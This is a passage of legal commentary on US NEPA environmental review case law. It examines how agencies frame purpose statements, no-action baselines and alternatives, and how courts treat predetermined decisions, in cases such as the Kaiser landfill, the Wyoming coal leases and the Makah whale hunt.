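A narrow purpose is easier to defend when Congress has chosen it, which it had not done for Marion. *Miller v. United States* (1981), an Environmental Law Reporter summary of an appeals court ruling from Arkansas, describes a case in which the Corps had compared five dam sites for the city of Conway's water supply. The Corps did not have to consider a regional system because Congress had authorised only a smaller one.

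### A landfill with four purposes

In *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a purpose statement made up mostly of the applicant's wishes. Kaiser owned a disused iron mine a mile and a half from Joshua Tree National Park in California and wanted to turn it into the largest landfill in the United States. The company offered the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the country's public land, 2,846 acres of private desert in exchange for 3,481 acres around the mine.

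The EIS gave the project four purposes: to meet southern California's long-term need for landfill space, provide long-term income from the landfill, find a profitable use for the mine's by-products, and guide development of the old mining town on the site. The judges found that only the first was a BLM need. The other three served Kaiser, which would receive the income, owned the by-products and ran the town.

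The BLM studied six options in detail. Every option except no action put a landfill at the mine and required at least part of the land exchange. Landfills elsewhere and waste diversion could have helped with the shortage of landfill space, but the BLM dropped them because they did not serve Kaiser's other aims. The court found both the purpose statement and the range of options unlawful. A 2026 ruling on Colorado's Gross Reservoir also concerned a project with several purposes.

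The judges quoted Thomas's opinion with approval but reached the opposite result. They relied partly on the BLM's handbook, under which the agency's purpose, not the applicant's, sets the range of options. The two agencies also had different roles. In the Toledo EIS, the FAA had accepted that the range should be wide when the government acts as an owner and narrower when it approves someone else's project. The BLM owned the land Kaiser wanted, so it had good reason to ask what the public needed from the exchange.

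Judge Stephen Trott dissented, pointing out that the EIS had twelve pages on the shortage of landfill space and that the law forbids agencies to ignore an applicant's aims. He added that Kaiser had applied twenty years earlier, the project had cost more than $50 million, and the file had passed 50,000 pages. His evidence showed that southern California needed more landfill space, but not that the space had to be at Kaiser's mine.

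In July 2010 the court declined to rehear the case. Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, Middleton (2010) argued in *9th Circuit declines to rehear National Parks & Conservation Assoc. v. BLM* that the exchange should have benefited everyone, since the government would have gained land in critical habitat for the desert tortoise.

### Can a permit agency question a private business?

The best defence of the Toledo decision is that officials are bad at making business decisions for companies. Thomas wrote in a footnote that the FAA had neither the expertise nor the incentives to review Burlington's choice, because it had no shareholders who would suffer if it got the answer wrong. Studying a site that the applicant will never use can also waste a lot of time. When the Seventh Circuit ruled, Marion had been waiting eight years for a new water supply.

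This defence works better for commercial judgements than for facts. An agency does not need airline expertise to ask for a consultants' report or to find out whether Fort Wayne has made a new offer. In the Marion case, the Corps ruled out Rend Lake without checking its belief that the lake was unavailable, and learned that this was wrong only after publishing its final EIS.

The opposing worry is that an applicant who can define the purpose can control which alternatives count. Kirsch and Rippy warned that, on a broad reading of Thomas's opinion, any applicant could reduce the study to a choice between its plan and nothing by refusing to consider changes. They preferred to read the case narrowly, because the neighbours had not challenged the FAA's statement of need. But the opinion has been influential. The National Academies identify its account of the FAA's role as key to the court's decision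 in a later airport case, *Bensenville*.

Kirsch and Rippy proposed separating need from purpose. The need would be an objective account of the problem, such as a region's shortage of electricity, and would set the range of options. The purpose would explain why the agency preferred one of them, and could reflect its own policies. This would stop an agency from using a side benefit, such as local jobs, to exclude other power sources. But whoever writes the statement of need can still write it narrowly. Kirsch and Rippy conceded that if the need was a hub for Burlington at Toledo, the FAA was right to study only two options.

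It may be more useful to ask whether a clause in the purpose statement describes a result the applicant wants or a means of getting it. Marion and the Water District wanted enough water, and a single reservoir was a means. The agency should therefore have to show why the means is necessary before using it to exclude other options. This distinction is easy to apply to Marion but doesn't resolve Toledo, because the location was a result for the Port Authority and a means for Burlington.

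### Applicants' goals in the rules since 2020

The CEQ's 1978 rules required agencies to briefly state the "underlying purpose and need to which the agency is responding". Its 1981 guidance, which Buckley quoted, told agencies to consider options that were practical or feasible, not just those the applicant found desirable. The courts disagreed partly because neither text specified how much weight to give the applicant's goals.

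In 2020 new CEQ rules required an agency reviewing an application to base the purpose and need on the applicant's goals and the agency's own authority. The rules also defined reasonable alternatives as options that were feasible, met the purpose and need and, where applicable, met the applicant's goals. In 2022, under a new administration, the CEQ removed both references to the applicant's goals.

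When Congress set its own conditions for alternatives in 2023, it left out the applicant's goals. It also required every review to state the purpose and need for the "proposed agency action", which fits the view that the purpose belongs to the agency. But the wording does not forbid an agency from adopting an applicant's goals as its own, as Thomas allowed the FAA to do. The law also now lets a sponsor write the study, so the sponsor may write the first draft of the purpose statement too.

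A June 2025 ruling on Willow, an oil project in northern Alaska, shows another way to challenge a narrow standard. The BLM had refused to study some smaller versions of the project in detail because they would not allow full development of the oil field. It then approved a reduced version without explaining whether that version met the same standard. The Ninth Circuit found this arbitrary and told the BLM to explain itself, but left the approval in place. Two weeks earlier, in the Uinta Basin Railway case, the Supreme Court had told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental reviews. The Willow judges could still object because they were holding the BLM to its own standard, without having to decide whether that standard was too narrow.

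## Wyoming coal leases and the meaning of doing nothing

In the Toledo case, the FAA compared the Port Authority's plan in detail only with not acting. When a study compares just those two options, the result depends heavily on the no-action baseline. Officials who favour a project can predict that refusing it would change very little.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gives "no action" two meanings. For a proposed new project, it means that the project does not go ahead. When an agency is revising its plan for something it already runs, such as a national forest, it means that present management continues. The CEQ thought it would be useless to compare a new forest plan with a forest that nobody managed.

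The choice of meaning can greatly change a plan's estimated effect. Suppose a forest plan lets loggers cut 1,000 acres a year and the agency proposes 1,200. The new plan adds 200 acres a year compared with present management, but 1,200 compared with an unlogged forest. Present management is the more realistic forecast, but using it as the baseline leaves out the effects of the first 1,000 acres. The CEQ therefore expected agencies to include some plans with less development than the current one.

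According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory article, *Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, the meaning of "no action" seems clear for new proposals but is ambiguous for continuing actions. A lease that lets an existing mine dig into new ground has features of both.

The CEQ also told agencies to include other people's predictable reactions in the no-action option. If refusing a railway would lead someone to build a road and send more trucks along it, the agency should count the trucks. The CEQ has since withdrawn this guidance, but an honest forecast still has to take such reactions into account. An agency can also use them to justify approving almost anything, by claiming that someone else would do the same damage.

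### Coal that someone else would dig

In the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), two environmental groups challenged the approval of four coal leases near Wright, Wyoming, in the Powder River Basin, which produced 38.5 percent of the country's coal in 2008. The leases covered about two billion tons and would keep one existing mine running for roughly four more years and another for roughly nine. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, almost a fifth of US output. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6 percent of US emissions in 2008.

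In its 2010 EIS, the BLM concluded that refusing the leases was unlikely to reduce national emissions. It reasoned that a growing population would need more electricity, that coal would remain the largest source of electricity, and that other mines would supply any coal these two did not. The E&E News article *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* described this "perfect substitution" theory as a recurring agency argument.

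The argument can be written as a formula. Let *E* be the yearly emissions from the leased coal, and let *s* be the share of that coal that other mines would replace. If the BLM refuses the leases, emissions fall by *E* and then rise again by *s* × *E*. The difference between approving and refusing is therefore

*E* × (1 − *s*).

| Share replaced (*s*) | Difference if *E* is 100 million tonnes | Difference if *E* is 382 million tons, as at Wright |
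|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 million | 19 million |
| 0.9 | 10 million | 38 million |
| 0.75 | 25 million | 96 million |
| 0.5 | 50 million | 191 million |

The BLM's conclusion holds only in the top row. When *E* is large, replacing 90 percent of the coal still leaves a large difference. For simplicity, the formula treats replacement coal as equally dirty and assumes that whatever replaces the rest emits nothing. Gas-fired power stations emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal-fired ones, so if they made up all of the missing electricity, the difference would be about half as large.

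The value of *s* depends on how mines and their customers respond to price. Suppose that, for every dollar added to the price of a ton of coal, other mines dig *a* more tons and power companies buy *b* fewer. The price rises until these two changes add up to the missing coal, so *s* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is nine times *b*, then *s* is 0.9. Substitution is perfect only if power companies ignore the price, which makes *b* zero, or other mines can supply any amount at the old price. The judges described both conditions and found that the BLM had supported neither.

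### Why the court rejected perfect substitution

The BLM had offered no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons of coal at a comparable price. It had not examined how much coal those mines held, how quickly they could dig it or how much more it would cost. In its own decision documents, the BLM had written that Powder River coal was gaining sales mainly because it was cheap and that replacement coal would cost more. Higher prices give power companies a reason to buy less coal.

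The BLM had also relied on the 2008 energy outlook from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, but had left out the part about prices. In a scenario with higher mining and transport costs, delivered coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 than in the main forecast, and the country used 16 percent less coal. That is about 0.3 percent less coal for each 1 percent increase in price, a modest response but well above zero.

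In court, the BLM conceded that higher prices could reduce demand but argued that the growing need for electricity would outweigh the effect. The judges replied that nothing in the record showed it had weighed the two. The argument is also logically weak, because growth in electricity demand raises coal use whether or not the BLM issues the leases, so it mostly cancels out when the two cases are compared. Coal use could rise every year and still be lower without the leases than with them.

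Wyoming made a stronger case on appeal. It argued that the replacement coal would come from other mines in the same basin, with the same low costs, so the price would hardly move. This could have justified a value of *s* close to 1. But the BLM had not made this argument in its study, and its own statements pointed to coal from outside the basin. The judges would not uphold the decision on reasoning the agency had not used.

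The BLM asked the court to defer to its expertise. The best precedent for deference was a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that let nuclear regulators assume a permanent waste store would leak nothing. But that assumption played a limited part in the regulators' analysis, they had overstated the other effects, and the question was at the edge of scientific knowledge. The BLM's assumption was its main basis for treating approval and refusal as equivalent, and it made the climate effect look smaller. Judge Bobby Baldock agreed with the result but thought his colleagues should not have discussed whether climate science was settled, because the BLM's mistake was in basic economics.

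The court told the BLM to revise its study but did not cancel the leases. Companies were already mining three of the four tracts, and the parties had not argued about what should happen to the leases.

### The same mine under two sets of rules

A forecast can also go wrong when an agency overlooks that its own rules would still apply. The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Department of the Interior* (2010) involved the mining company Asarco, which wanted to expand its Ray copper mine in Arizona. Asarco offered the BLM about 7,300 acres of private land in exchange for 10,976 acres of public land, mostly near the mine.

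Asarco already held nearly all the mining claims on the public land, so it had a right to mine there without the exchange. The BLM therefore concluded that the company would mine in the same way whether or not it owned the land. The EIS had four options, including no action, but only one description of how mining would affect water, wildlife and air.

If Asarco owned the land, however, it would not have to submit a plan of operations. On public land, it would need a plan covering such things as waste rock, water, spills and the restoration of the site. The BLM would have to approve the plan, almost certainly after writing another EIS, and prevent "unnecessary or undue degradation" of the land.

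The Environmental Protection Agency had been asking for more information since 1994. In 1999 it warned that the exchange would let Asarco excavate and process about three billion more tons of material over 40 years. The EPA, the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Sierra Club all objected that it was wrong to assume mining would be the same with or without the exchange. The BLM answered a related point about when the law requires a plan, but did not answer this objection.

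The majority held that the BLM had to compare the likely mining with and without the plan requirement. Asarco did not have to file full plans first, because the BLM already knew a good deal about its intentions. The EIS listed how many acres would go to pits, roads and waste rock.

Judge Richard Tallman dissented from the Ninth Circuit ruling. He thought the majority had ordered an undefined extra comparison that was much the same as a mining plan, which the court had seemed to require in an earlier version of its opinion. His complaint has some force, since nobody can know exactly what conditions the BLM would attach to a plan it has not seen. But the BLM could have described the conditions it usually imposes on large mines and what they achieve.

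### The harms of not acting

The 2023 requirement to analyse the negative effects of not acting had a partial precedent. A 1969 Senate explanation of the original bill, which Kanatas and Smith quote, said that agencies should consider "the results of not accomplishing the proposed action". That wording includes good results as well as bad ones, while the 2023 clause covers only the bad.

The new clause arguably balances the comparison. If the Forest Service had left out the wood smoke it expected in the Methow Valley without a resort, refusing the resort would have appeared to leave the air cleaner than the agency expected.

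A careful reader can compare the two options to find the harms that refusal avoids, but other benefits of refusal are easier to miss. Planners told to list the harms of not building the dam on the Carmel River would have written about floods, but might never have mentioned that refusal kept up the pressure for zoning.

The Wyoming leases show how the 2023 clause could make a weak forecast more damaging. The BLM had claimed that the replacement coal would be less environmentally compliant than the leased coal. If officials assume that dirtier coal would fully replace the leased coal, refusing a lease looks worse for the environment than granting it, and the clause now requires them to analyse that harm. Whether the clause biases the comparison depends on the evidence behind the forecast, so it is fair only if agencies have to support their claims about the harms of refusal as carefully as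 their claims about the harms of approval.

### A pipeline credited with a change that would happen anyway

The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) concerned a proposed 32-mile gas pipeline in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, planned to replace a coal-fired unit with a gas turbine supplied by the pipeline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, wrote a 576-page EIS and counted the fall in greenhouse gas emissions from the switch to gas as a benefit of the pipeline.

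In its no-action analysis, however, FERC assumed that the turbine would replace the coal unit even if the agency rejected this pipeline. The Sierra Club argued that FERC therefore could not credit the pipeline with a reduction that would happen without it.

The court upheld FERC. The judges said FERC could reasonably assume that if it refused this pipeline, another company could propose and build one, and the TVA could then make the same switch. They saw no contradiction, because the baseline and the list of the pipeline's effects are used to answer separate questions, and more than one pipeline could cause the same result. They also noted that the Sierra Club wanted to count the turbine's emissions against the pipeline but leave out the emissions avoided by closing the coal unit.

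This last point is good, but the rest of the reasoning is less convincing. If either of two drivers would have delivered a parcel, the one who delivers it causes its arrival, but choosing him makes no difference to whether it arrives. A baseline is supposed to show what difference the choice makes. On FERC's own forecast, approving this pipeline would make little or no difference to emissions in the end, so officials should not have counted the reduction as a reason to approve it.

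The TVA, by contrast, had forecast that without a new source of power it would have to keep running its coal-fired units, and its no-action alternative had them operating well into the future. Against that baseline, it was fair to credit the pipeline with the reduction. But FERC used the TVA's forecast to calculate the benefit and its own forecast to describe what would happen if it refused the pipeline.

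All three judges joined this part of the opinion. They accepted that FERC "could have been clearer" about its assumption, and they dismissed a contradictory sentence in its order as a "garbled paraphrase". They relied on *Seven County*, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in the Uinta Basin Railway case. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, listed this decision among several since *Seven County* in which courts deferred to agencies.

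The Wyoming ruling could still survive under this approach. FERC could at least point to a specific customer, the TVA, which had agreed to buy all of the pipeline's capacity for 20 years, whereas the BLM had made a claim about the whole national coal market with almost no support. But a challenger who finds a gap in an agency's explanation now finds it harder to persuade a court that the gap matters.

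### What outsiders need in order to check a baseline

Outsiders can test a baseline only if the agency states the assumption behind it. In the Arizona land exchange, the BLM stated plainly that it assumed the same mining under every option, so other agencies could say the assumption was wrong. FERC's assumption about another pipeline was harder to find.

A single stated value is still a weak basis for a decision if small changes in it alter the result. The BLM could have reported the difference in emissions for several values of *s* and said which it thought most likely. This would not have required an elaborate study, and the Tenth Circuit agreed that NEPA did not oblige the BLM to run an economic model. The BLM told the court that it would have issued the leases even if it had found a significant difference, but it raised this too late for the judges to consider. If that was true, officials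 could have written in 2010 that the coal was worth, say, 38 million extra tons of carbon dioxide a year, which would have given the public a definite claim to dispute.

Disputing a forecast also takes knowledge and good timing. WildEarth Guardians told the BLM in its comments that perfect substitution was an oversimplification, but it gave no supporting facts and suggested no model, so it could not complain later that the BLM had failed to use one. The Environmental Protection Agency had the expertise and objected in detail, but it could not make the BLM change the Arizona study, and only a court did so, eleven years later.

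Looking at what an agency has predicted elsewhere can also help. In an earlier lawsuit over its mining rules, the Interior Department, which includes the BLM, argued that reviewing each mining plan would protect public land. In the Arizona case, it defended a study that assumed the same review would make no difference to how Asarco mined.

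## The Makah whale hunt and decisions made before the study

Even if a narrow purpose or a doubtful baseline biases the comparison, officials can still choose another option. But sometimes they have already given up that freedom by promising someone a particular outcome before doing the study. US courts call this predetermination, and one of the leading rulings on it concerns the Makah whale hunt.

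### A promise made in March 1996

The Makah, who live on the coast of Washington State, have a 1,500-year-old whaling tradition. In an 1855 treaty, they gave the United States most of their land and kept the right to hunt whales. They stopped whaling in the 1920s because commercial whalers had almost wiped out the gray whale. After the government took the eastern North Pacific gray whales off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe decided to start again.

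To hunt gray whales, the Makah needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, which banned killing them except by aboriginal groups that used the meat themselves. The Makah asked the US Department of Commerce to seek a quota of up to five whales a year, and the department's ocean agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), worked on the request. Trott (2000) gave these dates in *Metcalf v. Daley*, the ruling that later decided the dispute.

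| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The government agrees to work with the tribe. An internal NOAA report warns that a hunt could set a precedent for other tribes. |
| January 1996 | A NOAA official tells colleagues that the agencies have agreed to support the application. |
| 22 March 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement with the tribe. |
| June 1996 | The United States asks the Commission for a quota, then withdraws the request for lack of votes. |
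| June 1997 | A lawyer for two animal groups complains that the government has done no environmental study. |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft EA, 28 days after promising to write one. |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA signs a second agreement with the tribe. |
| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final EA and a finding of no significant impact. |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission's annual meeting takes place. It approves a joint US and Russian quota of 620 whales over five years, of which the Makah would take about four a year. |

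In the March 1996 agreement, NOAA promised to make a formal proposal to the Commission once the tribe had written an adequate statement of need. It also promised to monitor the hunt and to revise its regulations within 30 days of the Commission's approval. The draft EA came out seventeen months after the agreement.

Opponents, including Congressman Jack Metcalf, sued on the day NOAA finished the EA. They lost in the trial court, and in May 1999 Makah hunters killed one gray whale. In June 2000 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one.

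Trott held that an agency must prepare an EA, like an EIS, before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". NOAA had made such a commitment in March 1996. If NOAA had then found that the hunt would do significant harm, it would have had to write an EIS and might have had to break its promise to the tribe. In the EA, NOAA described whether to support the Makah as still undecided, although it had already settled that by contract. It also warned that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably cause a difficult dispute with the tribe. The majority thought it highly likely that the earlier promise had slanted the EA, but did not identify an error in the EA itself.

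Judge Andrew Kleinfeld based much of his dissent on that omission. He argued that officials write an EA because they already want to do something, so the court should read the document and ask whether it distorts the facts. He also thought the agreement left NOAA free to change its mind. The Commission might well have refused the quota, and even after it approved one, nobody could hunt until the government issued regulations. He read the second agreement as no longer requiring NOAA to issue them. He compared studying the hunt so early to paying the musicians for a wedding before the couple were engaged.

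His point about wasted effort is fair, since the EA and its supporting papers ran to 200 single-spaced pages. But NOAA could have avoided the waste and kept its freedom to decide. As the majority noted, the agency could have made its promise conditional on a finding that the hunt would do no significant harm.

### A second study with the same answer

The court told NOAA to set aside its finding, suspend the agreement and write a new EA. Trott wondered whether officials who had already promised the result could be trusted to redo the study. He considered ordering a full EIS but decided that would go beyond the court's role. He left it to the agencies to work out how to make the second study objective, but said they would have to prove that it was if the case came back.

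NOAA's new EA covered the quotas for 2001 and 2002 and considered four alternatives, including no action. Its stated goal was to accommodate treaty whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible" without threatening the whale population. The no-action alternative, which gave the Makah no whales, could hardly meet that goal, even if the staff examined it objectively. The government again concluded that the hunt would have no significant impact.

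Opponents sued again, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit found that the new EA left substantial questions open. According to the Associated Press' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002), the EA had not adequately examined how the hunt would affect the local whale population or what precedent it could set elsewhere. NOAA's own staff had raised the issue of precedent in 1995. The court required an EIS and held that the tribe had to comply with the Marine Mammal Protection Act.

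The second round partly supports Kleinfeld's prediction that a new study was unlikely to change the minds of the people who wanted the project. The second lawsuit succeeded because the opponents could point to specific gaps in the EA without having to prove anything about motives.

### A contractor who promised the finding

In Utah, a consultant promised a finding that only a federal agency could make. Officials planned a five-lane road through a riverside park in Salt Lake County, and the city of Sandy hired Horrocks Engineers to draft the EA, which the Federal Highway Administration would review and adopt. According to Ebel (2002) in *Davis v. Mineta*, the contract required Horrocks to distribute an EA by 25 October 1999 and the highway agency to sign a finding of no significant impact by 25 February 2000.

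The federal agency had not signed this contract, so the Tenth Circuit had to explain why the agency was responsible for the promise. First, federal staff had taken part throughout the process, and a memo of August 2000 suggested that the finding was already written before the public could comment on the revised EA. Second, the agency had failed to check the consultant's work properly. A law firm hired to help answer public comments had warned that the EA fully analysed only two options, the preferred road and no road. The agency received the warning and agreed with many of the firm's comments but did not fix the problems.

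Ebel wrote that this prejudgment reduced the deference the judges owed to the agency. They ordered the project halted while the case continued. The state complained that delay would be expensive, but the judges said the state bodies had largely caused this harm themselves by signing contracts that assumed the result.

A consultant's financial interest does not always invalidate a study. *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Env't v. Colorado Dep't of Transp* (1998), an Environmental Law Reporter summary, describes a highway case in which the same appeals court accepted an EIS despite a contractor's possible conflict of interest, because the state agency had supervised the work closely enough and the contract contained no enforceable promise of future work. In the Utah case, by contrast, the contract specified the study's conclusion and nobody corrected the draft.

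### "A done deal" in New Mexico

The Tenth Circuit set a stricter test in *Forest Guardians v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010). The Service wanted to release captive-bred falcons in New Mexico under a rule that gave the birds less protection than an endangered species normally receives. The falcons came from a private group, the Peregrine Fund. Forest Guardians, a conservation group, claimed that the Fund had refused to supply the birds without the rule, and that the Service had therefore decided to issue the rule before studying it.

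A Service biologist had called the rule "a done deal" in e-mails, and a biologist at the Fund wrote that the Service had promised it. The court found that these statements did not establish predetermination. Under its test, an agency predetermines the outcome only if, before finishing the study, it irreversibly commits itself to a plan that depends on the study reaching a particular result. Staff comments count only if they can fairly be attributed to the agency and tend to show such a commitment.

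The Service had also signed a grant agreement with the Fund before it finished the EA. The grant could grow if the Service issued the rule. Otherwise the Fund would be limited to activities such as research, captive breeding and contacting landowners. The judges said a binding promise to issue the rule would very likely have changed their decision, but this agreement allowed for either result.

The court treated *Davis* as an example of the same strict test. That is a generous reading, because the highway agency had signed nothing and could have refused to issue the finding, leaving only Horrocks in breach of its contract. In a footnote, the judges said the reduced deference in *Davis* meant that predetermination makes a court more likely to find that an agency failed to take a hard look. That explanation fits *Davis* better. The promise helped explain the faults in the EA, and the EA might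 well have failed even without the promise.

### The Navy's landing field

A North Carolina dispute raised the question of whether judges should read an agency's internal messages. The Navy wanted a field where Super Hornet pilots could practise aircraft-carrier landings about 31,650 times a year. It chose Site C, roughly five miles from a wildlife refuge where nearly 100,000 swans, geese and other waterfowl spend the winter. Its EIS concluded the birds would not be affected.

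Boyle (2005), in *Washington County v. United States Department of the Navy*, held that the Navy had not taken a hard look. The man who wrote the section on waterfowl had made one visit of about five hours to study the birds at the site. He cited a study, of which he had read only an abstract, as evidence that snow geese were disturbed mostly by small planes flying below 1,000 feet. The same research included a report that one such plane, flying at 700 feet, drove geese into the air as much as nine miles away.

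Under the heading "Reverse Engineering", Boyle wrote that he thought internal e-mails and other documents strongly suggested that the Navy had picked Site C in advance to appease people near its existing airfields, who were complaining about jet noise. According to the plaintiffs, the Navy then divided the aircraft between two bases to help justify a field between them. Boyle based his ruling on the Navy's poor analysis, which he wrote was enough on its own to establish the violation. He added that the Navy's need to defend an earlier decision made the faults "more understandable".

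On appeal in *National Audubon Society v. Department of the Navy*, Wilkinson (2005) agreed that the EIS was inadequate but said that the trial judge should not have given the messages any weight. He warned that if courts searched for an agency's real intentions, staff might stop debating frankly or putting ideas in writing, and that an agency made up of many people seldom has a single intention to find. He argued that if officials have merely justified an earlier decision, the study itself will show it, because they will have failed to investigate the harm or admit it.

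This worked well enough in the Navy's case, since anyone who looked up the research on geese could see that the EIS had misused it. But readers could not have known that the EIS's author had never read the research. The judge learned that from the author's testimony.

The Tenth Circuit rejected Wilkinson's approach in the falcon case. Its judges doubted that bias would always be visible in the study, and cited the first Makah EA as a study with no obvious fault. They were not worried about discouraging frank e-mails, because under their test only messages that in effect bind the agency can prove predetermination. The two approaches therefore usually lead to the same result when an employee writes that the decision is already made. The approaches differ more over contracts and formal promises. A signed contract is not evidence of a state of mind, so it is less clear that Wilkinson's objection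 applies to it.

The appeals court ordered a supplemental EIS but let the Navy continue some preparatory steps in the meantime. Audubon, whose national organisation had sued, later reported that the Navy had abandoned the site for lack of political, environmental and local support.

### Telling a preference from a commitment

An agency needs a proposal before it can study one, and by then somebody probably wants it to go ahead. Courts therefore let an agency prefer a proposal before the study but not commit to it, and they must judge from outside the agency whether it has committed.

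Contracts are the best evidence of whether an agency made its decision before the study, because a reader can use them to consider what would have happened if the study had found serious harm. NOAA would have risked breaking its agreement with the Makah, while the Peregrine Fund would have carried on with a smaller grant. The Tenth Circuit also cited an earlier case in which agreements between the US Air Force and the German defence ministry raised no problem, because the parties either signed them after the environmental review or delayed their effect until it was complete.

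Spending matters for a different reason, since it can change the right answer even if the study is completely honest. Trott cited a case in which the Forest Service planned to build a logging road first and study the timber sales afterwards. Suppose the timber is worth *V*, logging costs *L*, the road costs *R*, and officials value the environmental harm of the logging at *H*. Before the road is built, the sale is worthwhile only if *V* − *L* − *H* is greater than *R*. Afterwards *R* has already been spent, so *V* − *L* − *H* only has to be greater than zero. With invented figures of $10 million for the timber, $5 million for logging, $3 million for the road and $3 million for the harm, the whole project loses $1 million, but once the road is built, selling the timber gains $2 million.

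The Tenth Circuit noted that later Ninth Circuit cases had looked for commitments of natural resources, not necessarily of the agency's money. That test seems too narrow, because money already spent on land or designs changes the calculation in the same way a road does. In the Navy case, Wilkinson cited a 1972 ruling that stopped early work on a highway, in which the judges feared that continued investment would eventually make the official's review "a meaningless formality".

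Public promises are harder to judge. The Tenth Circuit contrasted the falcon e-mails with a case in which an assistant secretary of the Interior Department told a press conference that the government was firmly committed to banning snowmobiles in Yellowstone. Unlike the biologist in the falcon case, the assistant secretary spoke for the agency. By this standard, the Carmel River district's announcement that it was prepared to recommend a dam probably expressed only a preference, since the district could still have recommended something else.

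Dated drafts show the order of events, which may not be clear from the finished document. A finding written before the public has commented is suspicious, but the date alone does not prove that the agency had committed itself, because it could still discard the draft. It helps to know whether anything changed afterwards. In the Utah case, the drafts changed little even after the agency's own side had listed the faults.

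A test that depends on formal commitments is weak because an agency may pass it by keeping its promises informal. Kleinfeld warned in the Makah case that judges would push such promises into "the land of winks and nods". NOAA's mistake was easy to prove because it had signed a contract.

Outsiders also depend on the agency for much of their evidence. In the Makah case, the government gave the court 172 documents, with parts of 17 blacked out. The opponents learned of other documents through a freedom of information request, but the trial judge refused to order the government to produce more. Trott warned the agencies to expect scrutiny of every part of the next file. In the falcon case, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, pointed out that his colleagues had looked beyond the EA but not beyond the official file. Judges may look beyond that file only in very limited circumstances, such as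 when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

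## Who has to name the missing alternative

Objectors rarely have a signed contract showing that an agency decided early. More often, they argue that its study left out a good option. Judges then have to decide whether the agency should have found that option itself or the objectors should have suggested it while the study was still open. NEPA requires agencies to describe alternatives but doesn't specify how hard they must look for them. Courts worked out most of the answer between 1972 and 2006, in cases about oil, nuclear power, trucks and the Army.

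### Offshore oil and options outside the agency's power

In June 1971 President Nixon told the Interior Department to lease more of the seabed for oil and gas. The department planned to lease about 80 tracts off eastern Louisiana, almost 380,000 acres. In its EIS, the department was frank about the damage an oil spill could do to the coast and its marshes. A witness for the Audubon Society complained that the draft supported the sale even though its contents gave reasons against it.

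The department was much less thorough about alternatives. It listed eight other ways to meet the demand for energy, then wrote that analysing their environmental effects was beyond the scope of the study. One of the eight was to end oil import quotas, which the President and Congress had the power to do but the Interior Department did not.

Three conservation groups sued, and a trial judge blocked the lease sale. The D.C. Circuit refused to lift his order in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (1972). The government had argued that it only had to name the alternatives, without describing their environmental effects, and that it could ignore any option the department could not adopt itself. Judge Harold Leventhal rejected both arguments. He reasoned that an environmental impact statement also goes to the President and Congress, who could change the oil import quotas. The lease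 sale was one part of a national energy plan, and if each department discussed only its own powers, nobody would compare the parts. He suggested that the range of alternatives could be narrower for a single canal or dam.

Leventhal also held that an agency may not drop an option just because it would meet only part of the need. If extra imports replaced some of the offshore oil, the department could lease fewer tracts and spare part of the coast. The study manager on the Carmel River later gave this kind of reason for rejecting flood-plain zoning.

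The opinion is also an early source of the rule of reason, which limits the duty to look for alternatives. Under Leventhal's version, an agency can leave out options that would arrive too late, such as oil shale and geothermal power, which could not help until after 1980 when the department expected a shortage in the mid-1970s. The agency may still need to discuss an option that requires a new law, but not one as remote as repealing the antitrust laws. It does not have to make a "crystal ball" inquiry into effects it cannot readily work out. For the remaining options, it must give enough information for a reasoned choice, and it can cite other agencies' studies instead of doing its own.

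Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented in part, wanted to limit the list to options that were realistic in the time available. He thought ending the quotas was unrealistic because a country dependent on foreign oil could not resist high prices or defend itself in an emergency. He also could not tell whether his colleagues expected the department to discuss nuclear power or natural gas prices. His confusion points to a weakness in the rule of reason, since an agency may not learn which alternatives it had to discuss until a court rules.

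The same court later counted only options "in the agency's power" when it upheld the Toledo airport study. The two rulings can be reconciled, because the Interior Department was carrying out national policy while the FAA was ruling on one application. But most permit decisions are more like the FAA's.

### Energy conservation at Midland

In *Morton*, the objectors had commented on the draft and the missing analysis was easy to see. The dispute over two nuclear reactors at Midland, Michigan, was about an idea the objectors had barely explained.

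In 1969, Consumers Power applied to build the reactors. A coalition called Saginaw, which included local groups and the car workers' union, sent the Atomic Energy Commission 119 objections to the environmental study. It later argued that 17 of them raised the subject of energy conservation, which might have made the reactors unnecessary. Saginaw did not take part in the 1972 environmental hearings. It had claimed, for example, that the company's advertising encouraged people to use more power, but nobody offered evidence for this. The hearing board also said it had no business deciding whether Americans' usual uses of electricity were proper.

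The oil shortages of 1973 made energy conservation a serious subject. That August, CEQ guidelines mentioned it for the first time as an alternative to consider, and Saginaw asked the Commission to reopen the case. The Commission refused, saying it had to consider only conservation measures that were reasonably available, could be proved, and would together cut demand enough to make the plant unnecessary.

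The appeals court ruled for Saginaw, repeating its point from *Calvert Cliffs* that the Commission is not an umpire. The judges held that once a comment had drawn enough attention to an option, the Commission had to investigate the option far enough to decide whether it deserved a full study, and explain its reasons if it decided against one.

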